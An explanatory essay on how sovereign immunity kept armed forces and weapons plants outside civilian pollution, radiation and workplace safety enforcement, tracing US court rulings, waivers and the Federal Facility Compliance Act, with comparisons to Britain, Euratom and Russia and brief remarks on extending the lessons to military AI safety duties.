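# Binding Militaries to Civilian Safety Rules, and What It Teaches About Military AI

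## Sovereign immunity and the laws at issue

Armed forces store fuel, strip paint from aircraft, burn old propellant, run sewage plants and, in a few countries, process uranium and plutonium for warheads. A company that does this kind of work must follow safety laws, and a civilian regulator can inspect it, give it orders and fine it. A defence agency, meaning a government body that runs armed forces or makes their weapons, often does not answer to either. For decades, environmental, radiation and workplace safety laws either did not cover these agencies or gave regulators no way to enforce the rules against them, and the public usually learned of the harm long after it began.

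How to bind a military to civilian safety rules is an old question in environmental and administrative law. Legislatures now face it again with artificial intelligence, which armed forces buy, adapt and build. Most of the experience is American, because the US government both writes strict pollution laws and pollutes on a large scale. *When Uncle Sam Spills* (Staeheli, 2022), a guide for state regulators, puts the number of military bases inside the country at over 700.

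### Immunity and waiver

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue, fine or give orders to a government unless it has consented by law. Breen (1985), a former Army legal adviser, traced the rule partly to the medieval belief that the king could do no wrong in *Federal Supremacy and Sovereign Immunity Waivers in Federal Environmental Law*. Breen also cited Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's more modern defence from 1907. Holmes argued that a citizen can hold no legal right against the authority that makes the law on which the right depends. Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting in a later case, thought the doctrine conflicted with democratic ideas of a state's moral responsibility.

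A second American doctrine, federal supremacy, makes the problem worse for regulators. Since 1819 the Supreme Court has held that a state may not interfere with the federal government's work. Yet Congress wrote its pollution laws so that states do most of the enforcing, and the inspector at an air base usually works for the state. The federal regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), can issue administrative orders under some laws. But according to EPA's *Overview of the Enforcement Process for Federal Facilities*, it cannot sue another federal agency, because the Justice Department holds that one part of the executive branch may not sue another. That bar does not apply to states, tribes or citizens' groups.

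A waiver is a statute in which the legislature consents to specific laws and remedies. Congress consented to air pollution rules gradually, as Breen recounted. The 1955 forerunner of the Clean Air Act had no clause on federal facilities. In 1959 Congress asked federal facilities to cooperate with air pollution agencies "to the extent practicable", and in 1970 it required them to meet federal and state standards. The Supreme Court excused them from state permits in 1976 because the 1970 text did not clearly require permits. In 1977 Congress required them to obtain permits, keep records and obey state administrators.

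That excuse came from the clear-statement rule, under which courts read waivers of immunity narrowly and bar any remedy Congress did not plainly name. The Supreme Court restated the rule in *Department of Agriculture Rural Development Rural Housing Service v. Kirtz* (2024). Reginald Kirtz said that he had repaid a government housing loan but that the department kept reporting him to a credit agency as behind on it. He sued, and the department claimed immunity. The justices unanimously let the suit proceed, because Congress had made "any person" who broke the credit-reporting law liable and had defined "person" to include a government agency. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Congress need not use "magic words". But the waiver must be unmistakable in the statute's text. Courts resolve any ambiguity in the government's favour and cannot use what legislators said in debate to fill a gap.

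Suppose that in 1985 a state inspector finds underground tanks leaking at the same rate at two fuel depots, one owned by a private company and the other by the army. The state agency fines the company. The army is also breaking the law, because Congress brought federal tanks under state rules in 1984, but the state cannot fine it. Breen read the tank waiver of that time as covering only state standards, court injunctions and any sanctions a court might use to enforce an injunction. The state therefore has to persuade a judge to order a repair. The judge can fine the army only if it disobeys that order, and may let the depot keep operating in the meantime. The army pays no penalty for the months or years of leaking before the order.

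Lawyers call a fine for a past violation punitive and a fine for disobeying an order coercive, and much of the litigation has been about that difference. For underground storage tanks, Congress has since waived immunity from civil and administrative fines whether "punitive or coercive in nature", according to the current clause as published by Justia. It has not waived immunity from punitive fines for water pollution, and the Supreme Court barred states from imposing them on federal agencies in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), available on FindLaw.

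Hawaii has dealt with both situations. In October 2021 the Hawaiʻi Department of Health (2021) fined the Navy $325,182 over the operation and maintenance of its Red Hill fuel storage facility. The Navy objected, as a company might have, that most of the findings were mistakes or misunderstandings. A year later the department fined the Navy $8.7 million, mainly for 766 discharges over permit limits at a sewage plant near Pearl Harbor (Hawaiʻi Department of Health, *DOH issues $8.7 million fine, orders Navy to make critical repairs*, 2022). This time the Navy cited the 1992 ruling and replied that it "cannot pay the penalty as a matter of law", the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported.

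Even an express waiver is conditional. It usually subjects a federal agency to the law "in the same manner, and to the same extent" as anyone else, and military lawyers read this as protection against harsher treatment as well as a duty to comply. In *Equal Protection Under Environmental Law?*, Coon gave Air Force attorneys the example of a state that fines a base $7,500 for two months of missed waste inspections, although the state's records show that a company paid $2,500 for the same lapse. Coon advised them to tell the state that the base cannot lawfully pay the larger sum, and to offer $2,500.

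### The statutes

Six federal laws recur in the American cases.

- The Clean Air Act limits what factories, power plants and vehicles may emit.
- The Clean Water Act forbids anyone to discharge pollutants into rivers, lakes and coastal waters without a permit.
- The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA) governs hazardous waste from the moment a plant produces it until its disposal, and since 1984 has covered underground tanks.
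- The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), better known as Superfund, makes those responsible for contaminated sites clean them up or pay for the work.
- The Atomic Energy Act puts nuclear materials under federal control and leaves the Department of Energy to set radiation safety rules for its own weapons plants.
- The Occupational Safety and Health Act obliges employers to keep workplaces safe, but its definition of "employer" omits the federal government, so each agency head runs a safety programme for the agency's own staff.

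A seventh, the Safe Drinking Water Act, sets standards for public water systems, including those on bases.

The Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws* (2002) found that the pollution laws' clauses on federal facilities are highly similar, and that Congress modelled the later ones on the Clean Air Act. But the power to fine varies. According to Coon, a state can fine a base only under RCRA, the Safe Drinking Water Act and the lead-paint provisions of a law on toxic substances. Hughes's *Federal sovereign immunity versus state environmental fines* (2006) listed the Clean Air Act as unsettled. EPA can penalise federal facilities under RCRA, the Safe Drinking Water Act and the Clean Air Act, but under the Clean Water Act it generally has to negotiate a compliance agreement that the polluting agency also signs.

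Each of these pollution laws also has an exemption clause, which lets the president exempt a military activity from the rules for a limited time. The president must usually find that the exemption is in the "paramount interest of the United States", and it usually lasts one year, after which the president can renew it. Under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, the president can also exempt whole classes of weapons, aircraft, vehicles and other uniquely military equipment, and need reconsider these exemptions only every three years. Under CERCLA, the president can issue national security orders for sites of the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025).

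When Breen wrote, presidents had rarely used their power to grant exemptions. He found two under the modern forms of the air, water, waste and noise laws, both to house Caribbean refugees at Fort Allen in Puerto Rico. An exemption requires a president to make a decision and, in most cases, to make it again a year later. An exclusion keeps an activity outside the law from the start, so there is no decision for anyone to question. The definition of "employer" in the workplace safety law works this way.

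### Weapons plants under a civilian department

American nuclear warheads come from plants and laboratories owned by the Department of Energy, a civilian department, and run mostly by private contractors. These sites still belong with the military cases because the armed forces are their only customer for warheads, military secrecy covers much of their work, and the department has claimed sovereign immunity, as the Navy has. When Ohio sued over pollution from the uranium plant at Fernald, the defendants in the Sixth Circuit's *State of Ohio v. Department of Energy* (1990) included the department, its secretary and two companies, NLO and NL Industries. The department, rather than the companies, claimed immunity, and it pursued that claim to the Supreme Court.

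The arrangement goes back to the Second World War. Connor (1990), in *Government Owned-Contractor Operated Munitions Facilities*, described how the Army, desperately short of ammunition in 1940, built factories and hired industrial firms to run them, starting with a DuPont contract for smokeless powder. By 1944 there were seventy-two such factories. The companies accepted a lower profit than they might otherwise have expected, and in return the government carried nearly all the risk. Under the wartime contract for the St. Louis plant, the government bore every loss unless the company's senior managers had failed to act in good faith or with their normal care. By 1990 nine of the Army's contractor-run munitions plants were on the national list of the most dangerous contaminated sites.

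A regulator can also act against contractors, because a private company is not the sovereign. Connor counted nine defence contractors at government-owned plants who incurred fines totalling more than $1.5 million under RCRA between 1983 and March 1989. But a contractor may be unable to fix the violation it is fined for, because under the standard contract it could not modify the plant to meet an environmental standard without written permission from the Army's contracting officer. States are also limited by intergovernmental immunity, the rule that a state may not regulate the federal government, or single out its contractors, without Congress's consent.

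### Where safety law stops

The safety laws at issue govern bases, training ranges, plants and laboratories. Combat falls under the law of armed conflict, the treaties and customary rules, including the Geneva Conventions, that govern whom and what soldiers may attack and how they must treat prisoners and civilians. The proposals for civilian oversight that follow cover sites such as fuel depots and warhead plants, and would not give safety inspectors authority over combat.

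Whether civilian rules apply depends on the activity, so the same artillery shell can be exempt at one time and regulated at another. EPA's *Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) and Federal Facilities* explains that a shell is not waste while a crew is using it for its intended purpose. An unused shell becomes waste, and is then subject to civilian regulation, when the military abandons it, takes it out of storage to destroy it, lets it decay beyond repair or formally declares it waste. The Air Force therefore needs a permit to explode expired munitions on Guam. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit* reports that the Supreme Court heard argument in October 2026 on whether a local nonprofit may challenge the plan before the territory's environmental agency has approved the permit application.

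Environmental laws differ in how they treat military training. Firing a shell on a practice range counts as using it for its intended purpose, so hazardous waste law mostly doesn't regulate the firing, even in peacetime. The Clean Water Act covers more. Around 1980, federal courts held that the Navy needed a permit for the bombs it dropped into the sea during exercises off Puerto Rico, though they let the exercises continue while it applied for one.

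### Safety duties for AI

An AI safety obligation is a legal duty on whoever develops or runs a powerful AI model to assess what harm it could do, test it, secure its weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who steals them run the model), and report serious incidents to an authority. These duties usually apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more computing power than a legal threshold. They closely resemble the permits, inspections and spill reports of pollution law, and legislators have begun to exclude military use from them, as the European Union did in its AI Act.

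### Four views of who should enforce

People who agree that a navy should keep its fuel out of drinking water still disagree about who should enforce that. Defenders of self-regulation want the chain of command to set and enforce the rules, because commanders know the weapons and are responsible for readiness, the ability of forces to train, deploy and fight when ordered. Many state regulators want the military to face the same laws, regulators, inspections, orders and fines as a company. Others want a permanent body of independent experts with security clearances that can inspect weapons plants and report on them, whether or not it can also give orders. A fourth group relies on judges, injured people and the press, arguing that a military changes its conduct when courts can award damages against it and force it to open its files.

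## The case for self-regulation through the chain of command

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998), which is outside the chain of command, made one of the fullest defences of self-regulation in a report to Congress. It argued that no outside regulator should take charge of nuclear safety at American weapons plants. The Board is a small group of experts that inspects the plants and advises the Secretary of Energy, who may reject its advice. It had a stake in the outcome, because the plan then under discussion would have abolished it after about ten years.

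The Board worried most about delay. A regulator of civilian nuclear plants must allow hearings, reviews and court appeals, and a project's opponents can take part in them. Louisiana Energy Services, which wanted to enrich uranium, had recently spent several years in such hearings and failed to get its licence. The Board feared that opponents of nuclear weapons would use the same procedure to cripple the weapons programme. It cited government lawyers who had told a federal judge in 1997 that even a modest delay could do serious harm, since a nuclear deterrent works only if other countries believe in it.

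The Board also objected on democratic grounds. If the president and Congress have decided that the country needs a weapons plant, a commission that can refuse the licence holds "a ready tool to overrule the President and Congress". In a chain of command, each officer answers to a superior, and the most senior answer to elected leaders. A 2026 US memorandum on military AI also appeals to the chain of command. Divided authority creates disputes, and the Board warned that somebody would have to umpire them. Settling them takes time and money in peacetime, but in a crisis a commander might have to wait for a ruling.

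The Board also saw little use in fines. When a regulator fines a company, the owners lose money and can replace the managers, but when one federal agency fines another, the money moves between government accounts and the agency at fault has less to spend on repairs. The Board did grant that a fine draws attention to poor performance. That concession may be more important than it sounds, since bad publicity can hurt an agency's leaders even if the money stays within the government.

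Cost was another argument for self-regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, estimated that it would need 1,100 to 1,600 more staff and $150 million to $200 million a year to regulate all the Energy Department's nuclear sites. The department's staff estimated that adapting would cost the department $3.9 billion to $7.4 billion in total. The Board had cost less than $15 million a year, although it covered only the defence sites.

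Military officers usually also argue that civilian inspectors lack expertise and would put secrets at risk. *Defense Ministry Oversees Itself* (Filonov, 1996) reports that in 1995 General Yevgeny Maslin, head of the Russian defence ministry's nuclear weapons directorate, dismissed civilian inspectors as lacking experience with warheads and assured readers that there were "no grounds for alarm". Russia's military inspectors had meanwhile persuaded the president that civilians on submarine bases would make state secrets harder to protect, Kudrik (2000) reported for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona.

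### One commission for weapons and safety

American self-regulation in the nuclear field began with a government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred private commercial use of atomic energy and put the government's programme under a five-member Atomic Energy Commission, which made the bombs and was responsible for the safety of the factories. In 1954 Congress let companies into the business and, according to the NRC's *Our History*, gave the same commission the jobs of encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The 1954 law's "paramount objective" was to contribute as much as possible to the country's defence and security.

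Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave civilian reactors a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons plants got no separate regulator, and they passed to the Department of Energy in 1977. The GAO, Congress's audit office, noted in *Department of Energy* (2002) that the department and its predecessors had held legal authority to regulate their own nuclear and worker safety since 1946. Federal law still describes the Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator of the defense nuclear facilities", as quoted by a department official in Sosson's *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026).

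The department came close to giving up self-regulation. Secretary Hazel O'Leary appointed an advisory committee that recommended outside regulation in December 1995, and a year later she announced that she would ask Congress to phase in regulation by the NRC over about ten years. The NRC's commissioners voted in March 1997 to accept the role. By then O'Leary had left, and late that year the department settled for pilot projects in which the NRC only simulated regulation. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998) described the department's position as unclear. In 2002 officials called it "neutral" and asked for another study.

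### Britain, Euratom and Russia

In Britain, a civilian inspector can investigate an army training accident but cannot take the army to court. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which applies to the Ministry of Defence and to the armed forces within Great Britain. The defence secretary can claim an exemption for the forces on national security grounds, but HSE says this rarely happens. According to HSE's *Enforcement against Crown bodies*, nobody can prosecute the Crown, which here means government departments, even for ignoring an inspector's order to stop dangerous work.

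HSE can instead summon a department to a hearing and issue a Crown censure, a public reprimand without a fine for a breach that would otherwise have led to a prosecution with a realistic prospect of conviction. Individual officials have less protection. HSE's *Proceeding against Crown employees* states that a civil servant who wilfully or recklessly disregards safety should face prosecution like anyone else, though HSE will not prosecute an official in place of the department.

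In June 2017 a gun exploded on a Challenger 2 tank at the Castlemartin range in Wales and killed two corporals, Darren Neilson and Matthew Hatfield. Rheinmetall BAE Systems Land had produced the safety case, the document that sets out why the tank and gun were safe to use, and the ministry was responsible for making sure it was good enough. In mid-2026 HSE authorised a criminal charge against the company and a Crown censure against the ministry. Neither decision is a finding of guilt, but a court could fine the company, while the ministry risks only a reprimand.

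Of the 46 Crown censures on HSE's list since April 1999, 26 name the ministry or one of the armed services. Many came late. Fusilier Dean Griffiths died in a live-fire exercise in September 2011, and the Army was censured in September 2016. That was too late to help prevent the death of Private Conor McPherson, who had died five weeks earlier in a live-fire exercise that HSE later found to be poorly planned. The censure for his death came in May 2024. Still, Britain gives an outside regulator more power than most defenders of self-regulation would like, because HSE decides whether the military broke the law and publishes its findings.

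European nuclear law gives the outside authority less power. From 1962 to 1996 the Ministry of Defence ran a reactor called Jason at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, London, for training and research in the nuclear submarine programme. When Britain dismantled the reactor, the European Commission asked for general data on the disposal of the waste, which Article 37 of the Euratom Treaty, the 1957 agreement on atomic energy, obliges member states to supply. Britain refused, arguing that the treaty covered only civil uses. The Commission replied that the public needs the same protection from radiation whatever its source. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed, an adviser to the European Court of Justice, sided with the Commission.

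The Court sided with Britain in April 2005, in Case C-61/03. According to the summary in InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the Court's main reason was that the Euratom Treaty had no clauses protecting the states' defence interests (*Commission of the European Communities, applicant, v. United Kingdom*, 2005). The same states had put such clauses in the treaty founding the European Economic Community, which they signed on the same day, so the Court concluded that they had never meant the Euratom Treaty to cover the military at all. Oddly, the lack of an exemption clause therefore excluded military reactors from the start, whereas including one would have implied that they fell under the treaty unless a state claimed the exemption. Anyone who wants a safety law to cover the armed forces would do well to write that into the text.

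Russia tried civilian oversight and abandoned it. A presidential directive of 31 December 1991 put the safety of all nuclear materials, civil and military, under a civilian regulator, Gosatomnadzor. President Boris Yeltsin repeated the instruction in 1992 and 1993. The defence ministry did not comply, according to Filonov, a former commander of a nuclear weapons unit, and on 26 July 1995 Yeltsin withdrew the regulator's authority over the ministry's sites. The Russian Federation's law *On the Use of Atomic Energy* (1995), passed later that year, did not cover nuclear weapons or military reactors.

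Later events complicate the argument from expertise. Kudrik (1997) reported that the defence ministry's own nuclear inspectorate asked for the power to license military installations, and that the justice ministry turned it down for lack of competence. The 1995 law had left these installations to "other federal laws", but parliament had passed none, so no body could lawfully license them. Filonov also disputed Maslin's claim that the civilian inspectors were novices. The head of Gosatomnadzor's weapons division was a general who had spent 37 years in Maslin's directorate and the units under it, and many of his staff had served there too. A civilian regulator can evidently gain expertise by hiring people from the military.

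Secrecy grew after the change. Reeves's *Russian forces 'ignoring nuclear risks'* reported that Alexander Kanygin, a regional official of Gosatomnadzor and a former colonel, complained that the generals could now classify everything about their radioactive materials, including the roads on which they moved waste. From 1996, Gosatomnadzor marked its own annual reports for internal use only. Kanygin and Filonov were both on the losing side of a fight between agencies, so their accounts need to be treated with some caution. Russia's present regulator is still not responsible for the safety of military nuclear sites, according to NTI's *Federal Service for Environmental, Technological and Nuclear Oversight*.

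### The naval reactor programme

The best evidence for self-regulation comes from the US Navy's reactors. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) reports that by December 2024 the Navy's ships had steamed more than 177 million miles on nuclear power and the programme had accumulated over 7,600 reactor-years of operation. The programme also states that it has had no adverse effect on human health or the environment. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) puts the distance at more than 179 million miles and credits the standards of Admiral Hyman Rickover, the programme's founder.

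In Executive Order 12344, President Ronald Reagan formalized the unusual structure that Rickover left behind (Reagan Library, 1982). One director runs the programme in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The term is eight years, and both departments' secretaries must agree to end it early. The director controls reactors from research and design to disposal, sets and enforces the radiation safety standards, and has a say in choosing the people who operate and maintain the plants. A naval officer in the post is nominated for the rank of full admiral. The director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations but can go directly to either secretary. Under the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), the order stays in force until a new law changes it, so a president cannot undo the arrangement alone.

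Suppose a fleet commander wants a submarine to sail although its reactor is overdue for an inspection. The director of Naval Reactors wrote the inspection rule and helped select the officers who run the reactor. If the commander insists, the director can take the matter to the Secretary of the Navy with little risk of being replaced for it. The Navy is regulating itself, but the commander who wants the submarine to sail controls neither the rule nor the person who enforces it.

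The programme's record on reactor operation looks very good, but mileage is weak evidence about leaks or exposures, and nearly all the other evidence comes from the programme itself. Three members of its staff wrote the latest annual environmental report, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026), and the director's name is on the approval line. Congress also kept the programme out of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's remit. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM* (2026), GAO reported in May 2026 that the programme estimated its environmental liabilities at $6.5 billion because it has to clean up radioactive contamination at four sites. That liability does not prove that anybody was harmed, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim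 of no adverse effect on the environment.

The nuclear weapons plants, which regulate themselves under the same Department of Energy, lack most of these features. Four secretaries headed the department in the Board's first nine years, about the length of one naval director's term. The department had no common programme to ensure that staff in critical safety posts were technically qualified until the Board pressed for one in 1993. Its internal safety office oversaw contractors at more than 200 high-hazard nuclear facilities, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008), and was the only such office meant to be independent of production officials. GAO found that critical safety posts there were vacant, the inspection schedule had gaps, some violations kept recurring, and the office restricted public access to safety information, according to a summary by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.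 GAO urged Congress to consider an outside regulator if the department did not improve.

The naval programme also has an easier task. It runs 97 reactors from one small headquarters. It also has a strong reason to stay trustworthy, because its ships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 foreign countries and dependencies, and a government that loses confidence in the reactors can close its harbours to the ships. Foreign governments have no such leverage over a fuel depot in Hawaii or a plutonium plant in Colorado. The programme is therefore good evidence that a military can regulate itself when it gives a qualified person long tenure and real power over operations, but weak evidence for leaving safety to an ordinary chain of command, which usually offers neither.

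### Why agencies resist their equals

Self-regulation may have lasted so long because agencies resist regulation by their equals, rather than because governments compared it with the alternatives and found it better. Wilson and Rachal (1977) offered this explanation in *Can the Government Regulate Itself?*, now in the archive of the journal National Affairs. Their essay starts from the problem that even an efficient and responsive agency may fail when its task is to change another agency's behaviour.

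A regulator can take away the licence or money of a company that defies it, but it does not outrank a defence ministry, which has its own legal mandate, budget and allies in the legislature. If the ministry refuses to comply, the regulator has to appeal to a superior they share, who is also responsible for national defence. Gosatomnadzor had the backing of three presidential directives and a staff of former weapons officers, but the defence ministry ignored it until Yeltsin took the ministry's side. EPA, which cannot sue the Navy, also depends on a superior it shares with the military.

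Wilson and Rachal's argument implies that a military will probably defend self-regulation whether or not it works, so the fact that self-regulation has lasted is poor evidence that it is safe. This does not prove that self-regulation is unsafe, and the Board could have quoted the argument to support its own view that setting one agency over another is bad policy. The argument also suggests that an outside enforcer would need a source of power that the defence agency's superiors cannot take away. An American state has some of that power because it does not answer to the president.

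## The case for the same law and the same outside enforcer

A state regulator does not answer to the president and already inspects the factories and landfills around a military base. A pollutant does the same damage whether the military or a company releases it. Many state officials conclude that the military does not need its own safety regime and should have the same law and the same enforcer as its neighbours. Eight state attorneys general (2002) argued this before the Senate when the Department of Defense asked Congress to loosen three pollution laws. One of their examples was Bourne, a town on Cape Cod. It had closed half its drinking-water wells because perchlorate, a chemical associated with explosives, had spread through the groundwater from a military reservation.

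They also argued that a rule without a penalty is only advice. Congress had tried advice on air pollution from 1959, and by 1970 a Senate committee was calling federal agencies "notoriously laggard in abating pollution". The attorneys general told the Senate that agencies, especially the Department of Defense, complied far more often when a state could penalise them. By 1992 most of Congress agreed. According to Percival's *Overcoming Interpretive Formalism*, a Senate committee called equal treatment of federal agencies a "cornerstone of Federal environmental law". Yet Congress took more than twenty years to write that principle in terms that courts would enforce, and it still has not done so for water pollution.

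### Permits: the rulings of 1976

The dispute behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hancock v. Train* (1976) began in 1972, when EPA approved Kentucky's clean-air plan, which forbade anyone to run a source of air pollution without a state permit. A state official wrote to ask for permit applications from Fort Knox, Fort Campbell, an Army depot, two power plants of the federal Tennessee Valley Authority and the uranium enrichment plant at Paducah. All of them refused. Fort Campbell replied that Army regulations did not allow it to apply, but enclosed information about its heating plants. The Tennessee Valley Authority denied that it had to apply, but filled in its emissions data on the state's application forms.

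Kentucky sued because it wanted enforcement power as well as data. It could attach conditions to a permit and revoke the permit if a plant broke them, and it told the Court that it had no other way to make a plant keep to a clean-up schedule. The statute seemed to support Kentucky. Since 1970, it had required federal facilities to comply with state "requirements respecting control and abatement of air pollution" to the same extent as anyone else.

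Seven of the nine justices ruled for the federal government. Justice Byron White wrote that a state may regulate federal installations only where Congress has made its permission "clear and unambiguous", and he pointed out that Congress had not required compliance with all state requirements. He concluded that the Army had to meet emission limits and deadlines, which reduce pollution, but did not need permits, which are a means of enforcing the limits. He also worried that a state could in effect shut down a base by refusing a permit, because a plant without one may not operate even if it meets every limit. Kentucky complained that a duty nobody can enforce is meaningless. White replied that a state could still sue in federal court over the emission limits themselves.

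Percival traces the division between limits and procedures partly to the White House. In 1970 President Richard Nixon ordered federal agencies to conform to state standards, and at least one state cited that order in court. During the litigation, Nixon replaced it with an order that called on agencies to meet "substantive" state standards but did not require them to follow state "administrative procedures". The agencies then won in court on the same distinction.

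On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court (1976) held in *EPA v. California* that federal facilities needed no state water permits, because Congress had not required them clearly enough. The states had seemed to have a stronger case on water, because the Clean Water Act already had a national permit programme that EPA could hand over to the states, and it required federal facilities to pay "reasonable service charges". An appeal court had reasoned that Congress was unlikely to make the Army pay fees for a permit it did not need.

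In both opinions the Court told Congress that it could amend the law if the justices had misread it. Congress responded within four months in the hazardous waste law, RCRA, which made federal facilities obey "all" requirements, "both substantive and procedural", and expressly mentioned permits. In 1977 it rewrote the clauses on federal facilities in the air, water and drinking-water laws. The new air clause covered permits, state agency orders, and "any process and sanction", whether or not a court enforced it. A House committee complained that Congress had meant "to settle these matters once and for all" in 1970. The air ruling and the litigation before it had kept states from effectively regulating air pollution from federal facilities for seven years.

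Congress added another sentence to the Clean Water Act, limiting federal liability to civil penalties "arising under Federal law" and penalties that a state or local court imposes to enforce its own orders. Fifteen years later, Ohio lost its case partly because of that sentence.

### Weapons plants: *LEAF v. Hodel*

The Department of Energy claimed that RCRA did not apply to its weapons plants. In May 1983 it admitted that the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which makes parts for nuclear weapons, had released two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the department. The department relied on a clause that exempts activities under the Atomic Energy Act from RCRA, except where applying RCRA is "not inconsistent" with that act.

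The department argued that the two laws were inconsistent throughout. The Atomic Energy Act gave states no say over federal plants, let the department set its own waste standards and kept weapons data secret, while RCRA required state permits, outside standards and public access. In the meantime, the department had an internal order on chemical waste that directed its plants to follow EPA's procedures "to the extent practicable". Congress had used the same phrase in 1959 when it asked for cooperation on air pollution.

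EPA disagreed, and the government's own lawyers took EPA's side. The Justice Department's *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1984) concluded that RCRA generally covered the weapons plants, including its permits and enforcement. The department could escape a particular rule only if that rule clashed with a specific need of the nuclear programme. The opinion gave three examples:

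- a rule that would force the department to disclose restricted nuclear data;
- a rule that would prevent work that the Atomic Energy Act authorises;
- a rule that conflicts with an operational need unique to making nuclear material.

A state also could not use a permit or a court order to close a plant for breaking a rule that was inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act. This seems a sensible way to deal with secrecy, because the department could protect a classified figure in a waste report without exempting the whole plant from the law.

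Two months later, in April 1984, the judge in *LEAF v. Hodel* held that RCRA applied to the Y-12 plant. A later federal rule extended the principle to all the department's sites. The newsletter *Rachel's Hazardous Waste News* explained that EPA and the states would control the hazardous chemicals, while the radioactive part of the waste stayed under the Atomic Energy Act, so a drum of solvent contaminated with uranium is subject to both sets of rules.

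### Fines: *Department of Energy v. Ohio*

The 1984 ruling did not bring every plant into compliance. When Ohio sued over the Fernald uranium plant in 1986, the plant still had no RCRA permit, according to the opinion on FindLaw. A House report that Percival cites found that Fernald had released more than 300,000 pounds of uranium particles into the air over thirty-five years.

Ohio and the Department of Energy settled almost everything, including how much the department would pay if it owed a penalty. They left the courts to decide whether it did. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992) put the penalties Ohio sought at $250,000. That was very little for a department that spent about $20 billion a year, but the attorneys general of 27 other states filed a brief supporting Ohio because the ruling would bind them too.

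The department conceded that it needed permits and that a court could fine it for defying an order. It denied only that a state could fine it for past violations. In April 1992 the Supreme Court agreed. All nine justices found that RCRA's clause on federal facilities did not authorize such fines. The clause listed permits, reports, injunctions and the sanctions a court uses to enforce an injunction, but no penalty for a past violation.

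Ohio also argued, and three justices agreed, that the citizen-suit sections of RCRA and the Clean Water Act made the federal government liable for fines. Those sections let citizens sue "any person", expressly including the United States, and let the court apply the usual civil penalties. But the penalty sections also applied to a "person", and the general definition of that word left the United States out. Justice David Souter, writing for the majority, concluded that the government counted as a "person" only for the purpose of being sued, so the penalties did not apply to it.

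The extra sentence in the Clean Water Act was harder to explain. It made the United States liable for civil penalties "arising under Federal law", so presumably some existed, but Souter admitted he could not find any. "Perhaps someone was careless," he wrote, and resolved the doubt in the government's favour under the clear-statement rule. Justice White, who had written both of the 1976 opinions, dissented. He thought it "impossible to fathom a clearer statement" that the government could be sued and penalised.

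The justices also disagreed about whether states needed these fines. Ohio argued that federal facilities would not comply without them. Souter replied that coercive fines, once they begin, can be "every dollar as onerous as their punitive counterparts". That is true, but coercive fines begin only after a state has won a court order and the agency has disobeyed it. Until then, the agency keeps whatever it saved by not complying. When EPA sets a penalty for a company, it starts by estimating what the company saved by not complying and taking that amount away.

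Hughes later defended immunity by arguing that federal facilities had worked hard to correct the violations cited in enforcement actions, the vast majority of which carried no fine, and that individual officials still faced criminal prosecution. He also pointed out that many bases would rather pay a small fine and stay on good terms with the regulator. They cannot, because federal law forbids officials to spend money without legal authority, and an official who pays a fine for which Congress has not waived immunity could go to prison. This gives the Navy a good reason to refuse to pay and Congress a good reason to change the law.

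Justice Department officials also objected that states would use fines to fill their treasuries at federal expense. The amounts were too small to support this objection. A House committee found 27 cases in which states had sought RCRA penalties from federal facilities, and the average was $4,750.

### The Federal Facility Compliance Act

In September 1992 a federal appeals court relied on the Supreme Court's ruling to reject Maine's claim for penalties against the Navy, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Maine v. Department of Navy* (1993). Five weeks later President George H. W. Bush signed a law that reversed much of the ruling.

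Congress had been working on the problem since 1988. The House passed a bill by 380 votes to 39 in 1989, but it died in the Senate. In 1991 the Senate broke a filibuster and passed its own version by 94 to 3. The two chambers had not yet agreed on a text when the Court ruled, and the ruling pushed them to finish.

Congress's *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992* reads like a reply to Souter. It made federal agencies subject to "all civil and administrative penalties and fines", whether "punitive or coercive in nature", and whether for "isolated, intermittent, or continuing violations". It stated that the United States "hereby expressly waives any immunity otherwise applicable", and it added "each department, agency, and instrumentality of the United States" to the definition of "person". The old waiver had covered only waste "disposal", which let agencies argue that it didn't apply to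 storing or treating waste, so Congress added the words "and management".

The act also required EPA to take action against a federal agency "in the same manner and under the same circumstances" as against anyone else. That agency can ask to confer with the head of EPA before an order becomes final. EPA must inspect federal hazardous waste sites every year and charge the agency for the inspection. Officials are not personally liable for civil penalties for acts within their duties. They can still be prosecuted, although the agency cannot.

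Bush insisted that each agency pay fines out of its own budget, because paying them from the government's general fund for court judgments would "take away the coercive effect". That partly answers the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's argument that fines between federal agencies only move money around the government. A fine paid to a state leaves the federal government, and the state must spend the money on protecting the environment unless state law directs otherwise.

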